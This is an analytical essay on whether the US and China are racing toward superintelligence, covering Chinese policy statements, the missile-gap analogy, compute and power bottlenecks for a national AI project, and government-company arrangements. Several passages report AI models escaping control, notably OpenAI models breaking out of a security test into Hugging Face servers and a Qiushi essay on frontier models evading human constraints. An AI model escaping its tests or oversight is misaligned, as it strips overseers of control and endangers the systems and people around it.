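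Not everybody in the Chinese policy world thinks AI applications are producing much economic benefit yet. According to a ChinaTechNews summary of his article in the journal *Cultural Aspect*, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending on AI had yet to raise productivity much outside the technology sector, especially in America. His concern with productivity suggests that he doesn't expect AI to become a decisive weapon within a few years.

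Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his laboratory's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a September 2025 speech, calling AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. More recently, jacquesthibs reports, the developer Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but have thought less about what might come after it. Wu is an exception, at least in what he says. The distinction also appears in the official press. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published 彭 and 曾 (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation between a staff commentator and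 the AI scientist Zeng Yi, which opens by contrasting the enthusiasm for AGI with the way people talk about superintelligence.

Chinese authors also write about races. Zhou describes an escalating "model race" in which the gap with the United States keeps narrowing, and notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison. But this race is largely between cheap Chinese models with published weights and expensive American ones that customers can only rent. Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 all have published weights, so anyone, including the Pentagon, can download and run them. A state seeking a decisive strategic advantage would not let its best laboratories give their work to the enemy, but these releases are only limited evidence about China's aims. A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to undercut the leader by giving its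 product away, and it can stop once it is in front.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This fits a government that wants AI in every factory and office, but under control. China could still be racing, since Beijing could regulate commercial products strictly and exempt a secret programme.

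### The Qiushi essay

Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that it might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs records.

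The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is ambiguous, and some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the essay supports the stronger reading. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can iterate on itself, and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

The sentence ends a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the remaining pages are about poor countries' lack of computing power, the slowness of international negotiations and the absence of common rules. Qing Yuan recommends leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, drawing red lines, and starting international cooperation with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and climate warnings, but does not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan also complains that "individual countries", plainly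 the United States, treat AI too much as a security matter and repeatedly impose export controls.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) responded on the journal's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, that loss of control was a real risk, that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer, and that American policy paid too little attention to safety. The description of the danger became much graver between July and November, but Qing Yuan prescribes the same remedy as Zhong Yan in almost identical words: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI under human control at all times.

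The essay shows that the Party's editors consider human extinction through AI a fit subject for their most authoritative journal. The website carried the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so they evidently had no second thoughts. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. But one sentence in a journal cannot show what Xi believes, and it has not led to any change in policy so far.

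The text is also poor evidence that China will stay out of a race. A government that accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible has accepted a premise of the American case for racing. It might conclude that both countries need limits, the view Qing Yuan leans towards, or that it must not come second. China would gain from looser export controls in either case, so foreign readers should allow for some advocacy in the text.

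### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the boldest case against the scenario. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, are more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

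Rendall and colleagues also ask who gains from the claim that the two countries are racing. Some of its promoters probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and developers can cite China to oppose almost any proposed regulation. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier episodes in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated what foreigners were doing.

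That explanation worked better in 2025 than it does now. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American companies backed a slowdown, and the president cited China as the reason to refuse. The story no longer depends on the industry, whatever part the industry had in creating it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" also has to be read narrowly, because China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead in AI, and Alibaba has its own superintelligence goal. The further claim that the Chinese state seeks superintelligence in order to rule remains largely American.

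Advocates of racing can reply that a government that waits for proof of China's intentions may get it too late, because intentions are easy to hide and quick to change. The Party does not publish its military programmes, and a small leadership could redirect the country's laboratories without a public debate. Those laboratories already employ people who want to build AGI. Intelligence services have misjudged such efforts before. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

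This is a strong reason to watch China closely, but it is much weaker evidence that a race exists, because no public statement from Beijing could ever count against it. The case for a Chinese race would become far stronger if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights and papers, if leading researchers stopped appearing at conferences, or if the state took scarce chips away from commercial users and gave them to a single project.

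### Making the danger one describes

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) developed the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival. Somebody with authority, such as a president or a respected scientist, declares that the nation is in mortal danger. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures it would otherwise refuse, such as secrecy, emergency spending or even war, and ordinary objections about cost and risk lose their force. A securitised danger may still be real, because the theory only describes how people come to treat a danger as existential.

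It also matters whose survival officials say is at stake. The natural response to a threat to the nation is to arm, while a threat to humanity is more likely to lead to joint restraint, as with the international agreement to protect the ozone layer. Officials now describe AI in both ways: Mast and Banks speak of the nation's survival, while the sentence in *Qiushi* is about humanity's. Qing Yuan even uses a Chinese equivalent of "over-securitisation" to describe what the United States is doing, though a government can securitise a technology in secret while complaining about others who do it in public.

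Critics of *Situational Awareness* charge that Aschenbrenner's essays help to create the race they predict. In their account, Americans announce that superintelligence will decide who rules, and their government restricts China's access to chips and promises dominance. Chinese leaders, who had been focused on using AI in factories and hospitals, now fear what the Americans would do with superintelligence and start their own programme. American officials discover the programme and take it as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

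So far there is evidence for the middle of this sequence but not for its end. Qing Yuan blames American controls and exclusive clubs for a steady loss of trust between the great powers and the difficulty of cooperating on military AI and joint risk assessment. No public evidence shows that Beijing has launched a crash programme in response. China's drive for its own chips and AI also began well before the American essays, so those essays cannot have caused all of it. An advocate would add that keeping quiet about a real threat is also dangerous, and that Chinese strategists can work out the military uses of superintelligence without American help. Both points are fair, but it is still unclear how much Chinese suspicion, which would exist anyway, grows when American talk becomes louder and more urgent.

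### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of about 1960 shows how a mistaken fear of this kind can arise and what it can lead to. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and then used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The United States had none ready at the time. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

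In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September, after studying photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians now think that about four were operational. Even during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the 500 forecast and fewer than the United States had.

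The analysts of 1958 had little information about what the Soviet Union was building, so they estimated what it could build if it tried hard. Politicians and journalists then treated that estimate as a forecast of what it would build. Aschenbrenner reasons in much the same way when he plans for a full Chinese effort that he has not yet seen. Institutional interests also pushed the estimates up. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Navy gave much lower ones.

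Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he saw no missile gap, but the administration still went ahead with a large build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union began its own build-up and overtook that number around the end of the decade, creating the gap that had been imaginary in 1960. It is hard to say how far the American programme caused the Soviet one, because Soviet leaders also had their humiliation over Cuba in mind, but the American build-up at least gave them a large force to catch up with.

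The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, whereas Xi has made no comparable claim about superintelligence. In that respect, Americans had better grounds for alarm in 1960 than they do today. They could also look for the missiles themselves, and a few months of satellite photographs settled the matter. Photographs can't show whether Chinese leaders want superintelligence, but a serious attempt to build it would need enormous data centres and power stations, which are much harder to hide than intentions.

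## How much money, electricity and computing power would mobilisation take?

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about fifteen times the first estimate. That is a little over $30 billion in today's money. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, or nearly $150 billion today. The original totals come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 study, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. By August 2026 a single data centre in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, had cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, named after the site. That is about as much as the Manhattan Project cost after inflation.

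That comparison overstates today's effort, because the American economy of the 1940s was far smaller. Share of national output is a better measure, and the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4%. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put 0.4% of American GDP at about $122 billion a year. They also give an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, but that counts everything NASA did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Moon programme received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in Apollo's peak year, which would put all of NASA nearer 0.6%. An AI programme on the scale of these precedents would therefore cost roughly $120 billion to $240 billion a year, or slightly more now that the economy has grown.

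Private companies passed that level some time ago. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, follows their spending because so much of it goes into data centres. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. The 2026 total would be about $700 billion, which as a share of GDP is nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak. Some of the money goes abroad, and some buys warehouses and ordinary servers. But even if only half of it bought AI capacity in the United States, that half would still be almost three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

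So money is not the scarce input, at least while investors stay confident. The IEA warns that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay from their own funds, so construction now depends on conditions in capital markets. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. If investors pulled back, a government could keep construction going, and its money would matter much more than it does today. Companies build data centres to earn revenue, but a government could also pay for work that has no commercial customers, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

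A country could spend far more than 0.4% of GDP. At the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted about 40% of its output to fighting. Even 5% of US GDP would be about $1.5 trillion a year, and a government that tried to spend that much on AI at once would mostly bid up the price of chips and turbines already on order for other buyers.

### From a budget to a training run

Training a model takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Converting a budget into FLOP requires knowing how many chips the money buys, how much power they need, how fast they work and how long they run.

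In August, Epoch AI estimated that the Colossus 2 data centre had cost $35.8 billion and had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. An H100-equivalent is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit for adding together chips of different kinds. The cost per unit was about $32,000, including buildings and cooling. The computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts, or about 850 watts per unit. Cooling and other overheads typically add between a fifth and a half to that power draw.

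At full speed, these chips could perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, using numbers stored in eight bits. They never sustain that rate in training, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Berg and Ho assume 40% of full speed and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. On those assumptions the site could perform:

2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

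GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Colossus 2 could in principle train a model with roughly 360 times as much computation. In practice, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share the site, and they also use such chips to run experiments and serve customers.

Berg and Ho apply the same reasoning to a national budget. They suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar initially buys 22 billion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and this improves by 30% a year. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed. The calculation is then:

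0.8 × 244 × 10⁹ × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The estimate multiplies its terms together, so halving the budget halves the size of the training run. A developer can make up for a smaller budget by training for longer, but a 200-day run is a poor choice for anyone who believes that a lead of months decides the contest. The three-year budget totals $732 billion, about what the largest technology companies are spending in 2026 alone.

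### How large could a national project get?

Berg and Ho then estimated the supply of chips. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, took the American share, and supposed that the government put nearly all of those chips into one project, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents. They concluded that the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and some two years ahead of the existing trend.

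Much of the gain comes from putting the chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this step alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and advance the trend by about a year. It would be the cheapest step on paper, because the government would not have to buy anything. However, companies already use the chips to serve paying customers, whose money finances the next data centre, and to run experiments for the researchers whom the project would need. A government could take the chips for 100 days and give them back, but if it kept them for years, it would have to replace the private investment it had driven away.

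Berg and Ho's estimate also assumes that the project has political support and that Nvidia can keep delivering chips. They admit that a war over Taiwan, the crisis most likely to prompt such a project, might stop those deliveries. They also point out that developers train a series of smaller models to find out what breaks before attempting a run a thousand times larger than their last, and each takes time. Berg and Ho suspect that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

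Berg and Ho's figure for electricity looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and concluded that power would not limit the project before chips did. But 7.4 gigawatts is about 270 watts per unit, and the hardware at Colossus 2 needs about three times as much. If the project's chips were only as efficient as that hardware, they would draw 23 gigawatts before cooling. Newer chips will bring that down, since Berg and Ho expected efficiency to improve by 40% a year, but a project that had to finish by the end of 2027 would run largely on chips made in 2025 and 2026. If it needed 15 or 20 gigawatts at a single location, power would be a serious obstacle. Spreading the run over many sites could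 avoid some of the problem, but would require moving enormous amounts of data between them.

### The forecasts against the sites of late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November it put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, up by a third since August.

| Site | Main user or owner | Power for computing hardware (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
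|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI and Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

These power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking of the data centers is less certain than their general scale.

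Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast has held up so far. For 2026, he predicted a one-gigawatt cluster with roughly a million H100-equivalents, costing tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 has passed a gigawatt and matches the other two figures. He expected ten gigawatts in 2028 and a hundred-gigawatt "trillion-dollar cluster" in 2030. But the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, less than a quarter of his forecast for that year.

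A bigger site could still appear by the end of 2028, even on what is an empty field today, because good builders are quick. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, had the first 239 megawatts running by October, and reached 946 megawatts after sixteen months. Companies can also link several campuses for one run. But a tenfold increase every two years needs ever more power in one place, and nobody has yet broken ground on a ten-gigawatt site that Epoch AI considers likely to be finished.

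Computing power has grown faster than electricity use because chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, one site would reach 27 million H100-equivalents, the size of Berg and Ho's national project, in the spring of 2029, sixteen months after the project would have reached it.

The project would need to gather chips from many sites, because the largest has about a twentieth of the required compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that about 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by November 2025. The 13 large American sites then in Epoch AI's database held about 15% of them. Epoch AI now covers 99 sites, most of them American, which can together supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing hardware. At Colossus 2's level of efficiency,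 the project would need more power than that.

### What holds up construction

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the cost of the build-out at $4 trillion and says that 93 large "AI factories" will have a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain draws at its peak.

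A trillion-dollar cluster drawing a hundred gigawatts all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, nearly as much electricity as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The IEA bases its projection on the policies that governments have announced, so it does not show what a mobilised country could do. To run such a cluster, that country would have to go far beyond the present boom in data centres.

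The world has enough electricity, since a thousand terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of global demand, but it is hard to deliver that power where data centres need it. Builders can finish a data centre in two or three years, but a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long, as O'Sullivan (2026) notes in *Data centers and AI*. In several of the main markets, announced data centres would draw more power than the local system now supplies at its peak. Companies will not build all of them, and some developers apply for grid connections in several places at once, which lengthens the queue for everybody.

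Better rules for grid connections would help a good deal. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a connection, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency estimates that new grid technology and more flexible connections could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. With a flexible connection, a data centre agrees to draw less power during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain, so the grid operator doesn't have to build new lines for those hours. AI training suits this fairly well because a developer can save and pause a run, then resume it later.

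Developers can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. SpaceXAI did this at Colossus 2, installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get permission sooner there. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*. A new gas turbine now takes about five years to arrive, after orders rose by 70% in 2025, so on-site gas is no faster than the grid for most companies that order today. A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines for breakdowns and sudden peaks, and the IEA calculates that it must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses.

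Transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the data centre, take two to three years to obtain, and high-end memory takes one to two years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The IEA expects the shortage of this memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit, is another bottleneck. Only a handful of companies can do it, most of them outside the United States.

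Morales calls power grids the real bottleneck, ahead of AI chips. This is fair for a company that already has its chips on order. But for a country that wanted to double its total compute quickly, memory and chip packaging could be just as hard to obtain as power, and faster grid connections would do little for data centres without chips.

Manufacturers have so far responded to these shortages cautiously, planning only modest expansions of existing plants, as *The IEA Weighs in* describes. A turbine factory lasts for decades, and its owner can't be sure that the AI boom will last as long. Private money has not removed this risk, but a government could do so by promising to buy turbines for ten years, whatever happened to AI. The new factories would still need a few years before they shipped anything.

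Skilled workers are also scarce because they take years to train. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, and people who build substations and chip factories need at least as long to become proficient. Higher wages can draw these workers away from housing and hospital construction within weeks, which speeds up data centres but delays the projects they leave.

### China's position

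China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power stations and transmission lines much faster, but it is short of advanced chips. For example, the data centre that Huawei, its leading chip designer, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

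Huawei does not publish the site's compute, so Cottier and Bye estimated it. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and calculated how much heat the units could remove, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. In one photograph the fan blades had left coloured traces, a sign that they were turning. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the buildings already in operation held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about three quarters of the work of an H100, so the total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

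The 7% is based on the August figure for Colossus 2. With the late-November figure, Horinger's share falls to about 5.5%, and even the top of its range would be less than 10% of Colossus 2's capacity. The gap is not about to close, either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, while Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million a year earlier.

Horinger's computing hardware draws an estimated 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is about two and a half times Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, and the cost per H100-equivalent is higher by a similar factor. Matching Colossus 2's present compute with Horinger's mix of hardware would take about 3.1 gigawatts, which is a lot for one site but not for a country of China's size. It would also take more than 1.9 million 910C chips, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March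 2026. If Beijing had seized all of them and put them in one place, it would have had less than half of Colossus 2's compute.

Horinger is only one site, so comparing it with one other site does not show how the two countries compare. China also has other domestic chips, Nvidia chips it has bought and capacity it rents abroad. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs, though, and found only two other data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed a hidden one, but if it ran on Huawei chips, Huawei's estimated sales would limit its size.

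China's immediate shortage is in memory. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia to go from getting nearly three times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory to getting nine times as much.

### What an order can change

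A government can act fastest on things that already exist. It can approve a site in weeks, overrule a local objection, or tell a grid operator which customer to connect first. It may also have legal powers to move its own orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, but this delays other buyers, such as a power station whose turbine is diverted to an AI project.

| Limit | Usual wait | What an order could do | What would still take time |
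|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and local objections | Months to years | Remove most of the delay | Lawsuits and political resistance |
| Grid connection | Four to six years for a new line or substation | Move a site up the queue; allow flexible connections | Building the line |
| Gas turbines | About five years | Divert turbines from other buyers | Expanding the factories |
| Transformers | Two to three years | Divert them from other buyers | Expanding the factories |
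| High-end memory and packaging | One to two years for memory | Divert domestic supplies; press allies for theirs | New plants and reliable output |
| Existing AI chips | None | Put them into one project | Replacing the services that customers lose |
| Skilled workers | Four to five years of training | Move them from other projects | Training more |
| Test runs before a very large one | Weeks or months each | Very little | Learning what fails |

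A single project may be able to get enough capacity by taking priority over other users. According to O'Sullivan, the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, so even a project needing 20 gigawatts could get most of it this way. Berg and Ho's two-year acceleration is therefore broadly plausible, although their power estimate looks low and their date of 2027 is now very close. A country that wanted more compute in total, rather than just more in one place, would have to wait for new factories and power lines.

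Government orders would help the two countries in different ways. Washington could speed up permits and grid connections, which are among the main constraints on American builders. Chinese builders need little such help. Satellite photographs show that whole villages were cleared for the data centres at Horinger, where the campus may eventually have as many as 50 buildings. Those buildings need chips, however, and Chinese chipmakers ordered to produce more advanced chips would still have to learn how to make them.

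## How would governments and AI companies work together?

A government that wants more AI quickly has to deal with the companies that own the chips, employ the researchers and hold the model weights. It can subsidise them, buy from them, regulate them, give them orders, merge them or take them over. The further it goes towards a takeover, the more say officials have over the models, and the more of the cost usually falls on taxpayers.

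| Arrangement in the United States | Who controls the model | Who pays | Legal basis | Speed, secrecy and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy and faster permits | The company | Mostly investors | Tax, spending and permitting laws | Faster building; little added secrecy; managers answer to owners |
| Government as customer | The company, within the contract | Taxpayers, for what they use | Procurement law | Little effect on speed; secret military uses; courts can review disputes |
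| Mandatory testing and security | The company, unless a regulator or court steps in | Mostly the company | A new federal law | Slower releases; tighter security; more outside scrutiny |
| Compulsory orders | The company, under orders | Government, as buyer | Defense Production Act | Fast for existing goods; some secrecy; little say for Congress |
| Merged consortium | A joint board with officials | Investors and taxpayers | Antitrust protection and new funding | Pooled chips; high secrecy; few outside checks |
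| Public ownership | Government | Taxpayers | An act of Congress, with compensation | Slow takeover; highest secrecy; depends wholly on public oversight |

The American government already subsidises AI companies and buys from them, and Congress is debating testing rules. Nobody has merged the leading developers or taken one over.

### Subsidies and contracts

Subsidies speed up construction but give officials no say over what a company trains. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, and the Trump administration has since offered federal land for data centres. Even a public stake need not give officials control. In August 2025 the government converted money promised to the chipmaker Intel into about a tenth of its shares, without taking a seat on the board.

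A government that buys AI gains some influence through the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used records that The Intercept had sued to obtain and found that the military had a close relationship with all four companies. But a developer with many other customers can afford to lose $200 million, so it can refuse terms it dislikes.

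Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

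Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. A defender of the Pentagon could add that voters choose the government and that a company selling fighter jets doesn't get to choose the targets. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

The courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports her finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon can still decide that Claude doesn't suit it and buy something else, as Popular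 AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

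Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government could do this because it had other suppliers. If it depended on one company, or if one company pulled far ahead of the others, the government would have to accept that company's terms or find a way to compel the company.

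### Testing and security rules

By setting rules, the government would gain some power over a model without having to buy it. Federal testing now depends largely on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. In June the House science committee approved a bill to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

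The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. The largest developers would face the heaviest duties, including independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another House bill, introduced the same month after OpenAI's models escaped from a security test, would go further and let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

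Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators.

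Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock warned that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a dangerous model harder than under existing law. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

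After the criticism, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei has since proposed tougher legislation.

Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch targeted it. That fear is reasonable after the Pentagon dispute, and a court hearing would protect a developer from a vindictive official. But a hearing would take time, and the model in question might already be running. A law could address both concerns by letting officials impose a short emergency halt and requiring a judge to review it within days.

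Testing also depends on officials knowing what to test. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in government and the laboratories that companies use their policy staff to filter what officials learn. They want officials to be able to talk directly to researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers. This would cost very little and would be useful whether or not a national project followed.

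### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president allocate scarce materials and require companies to put government orders ahead of other work. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI comes from this power. The Act also lets the government lend to manufacturers, promise to buy their output, demand information from companies, and shield rivals from antitrust law when they cooperate under an approved agreement. A person who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

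In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president can therefore impose or remove such a duty without a vote in Congress. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

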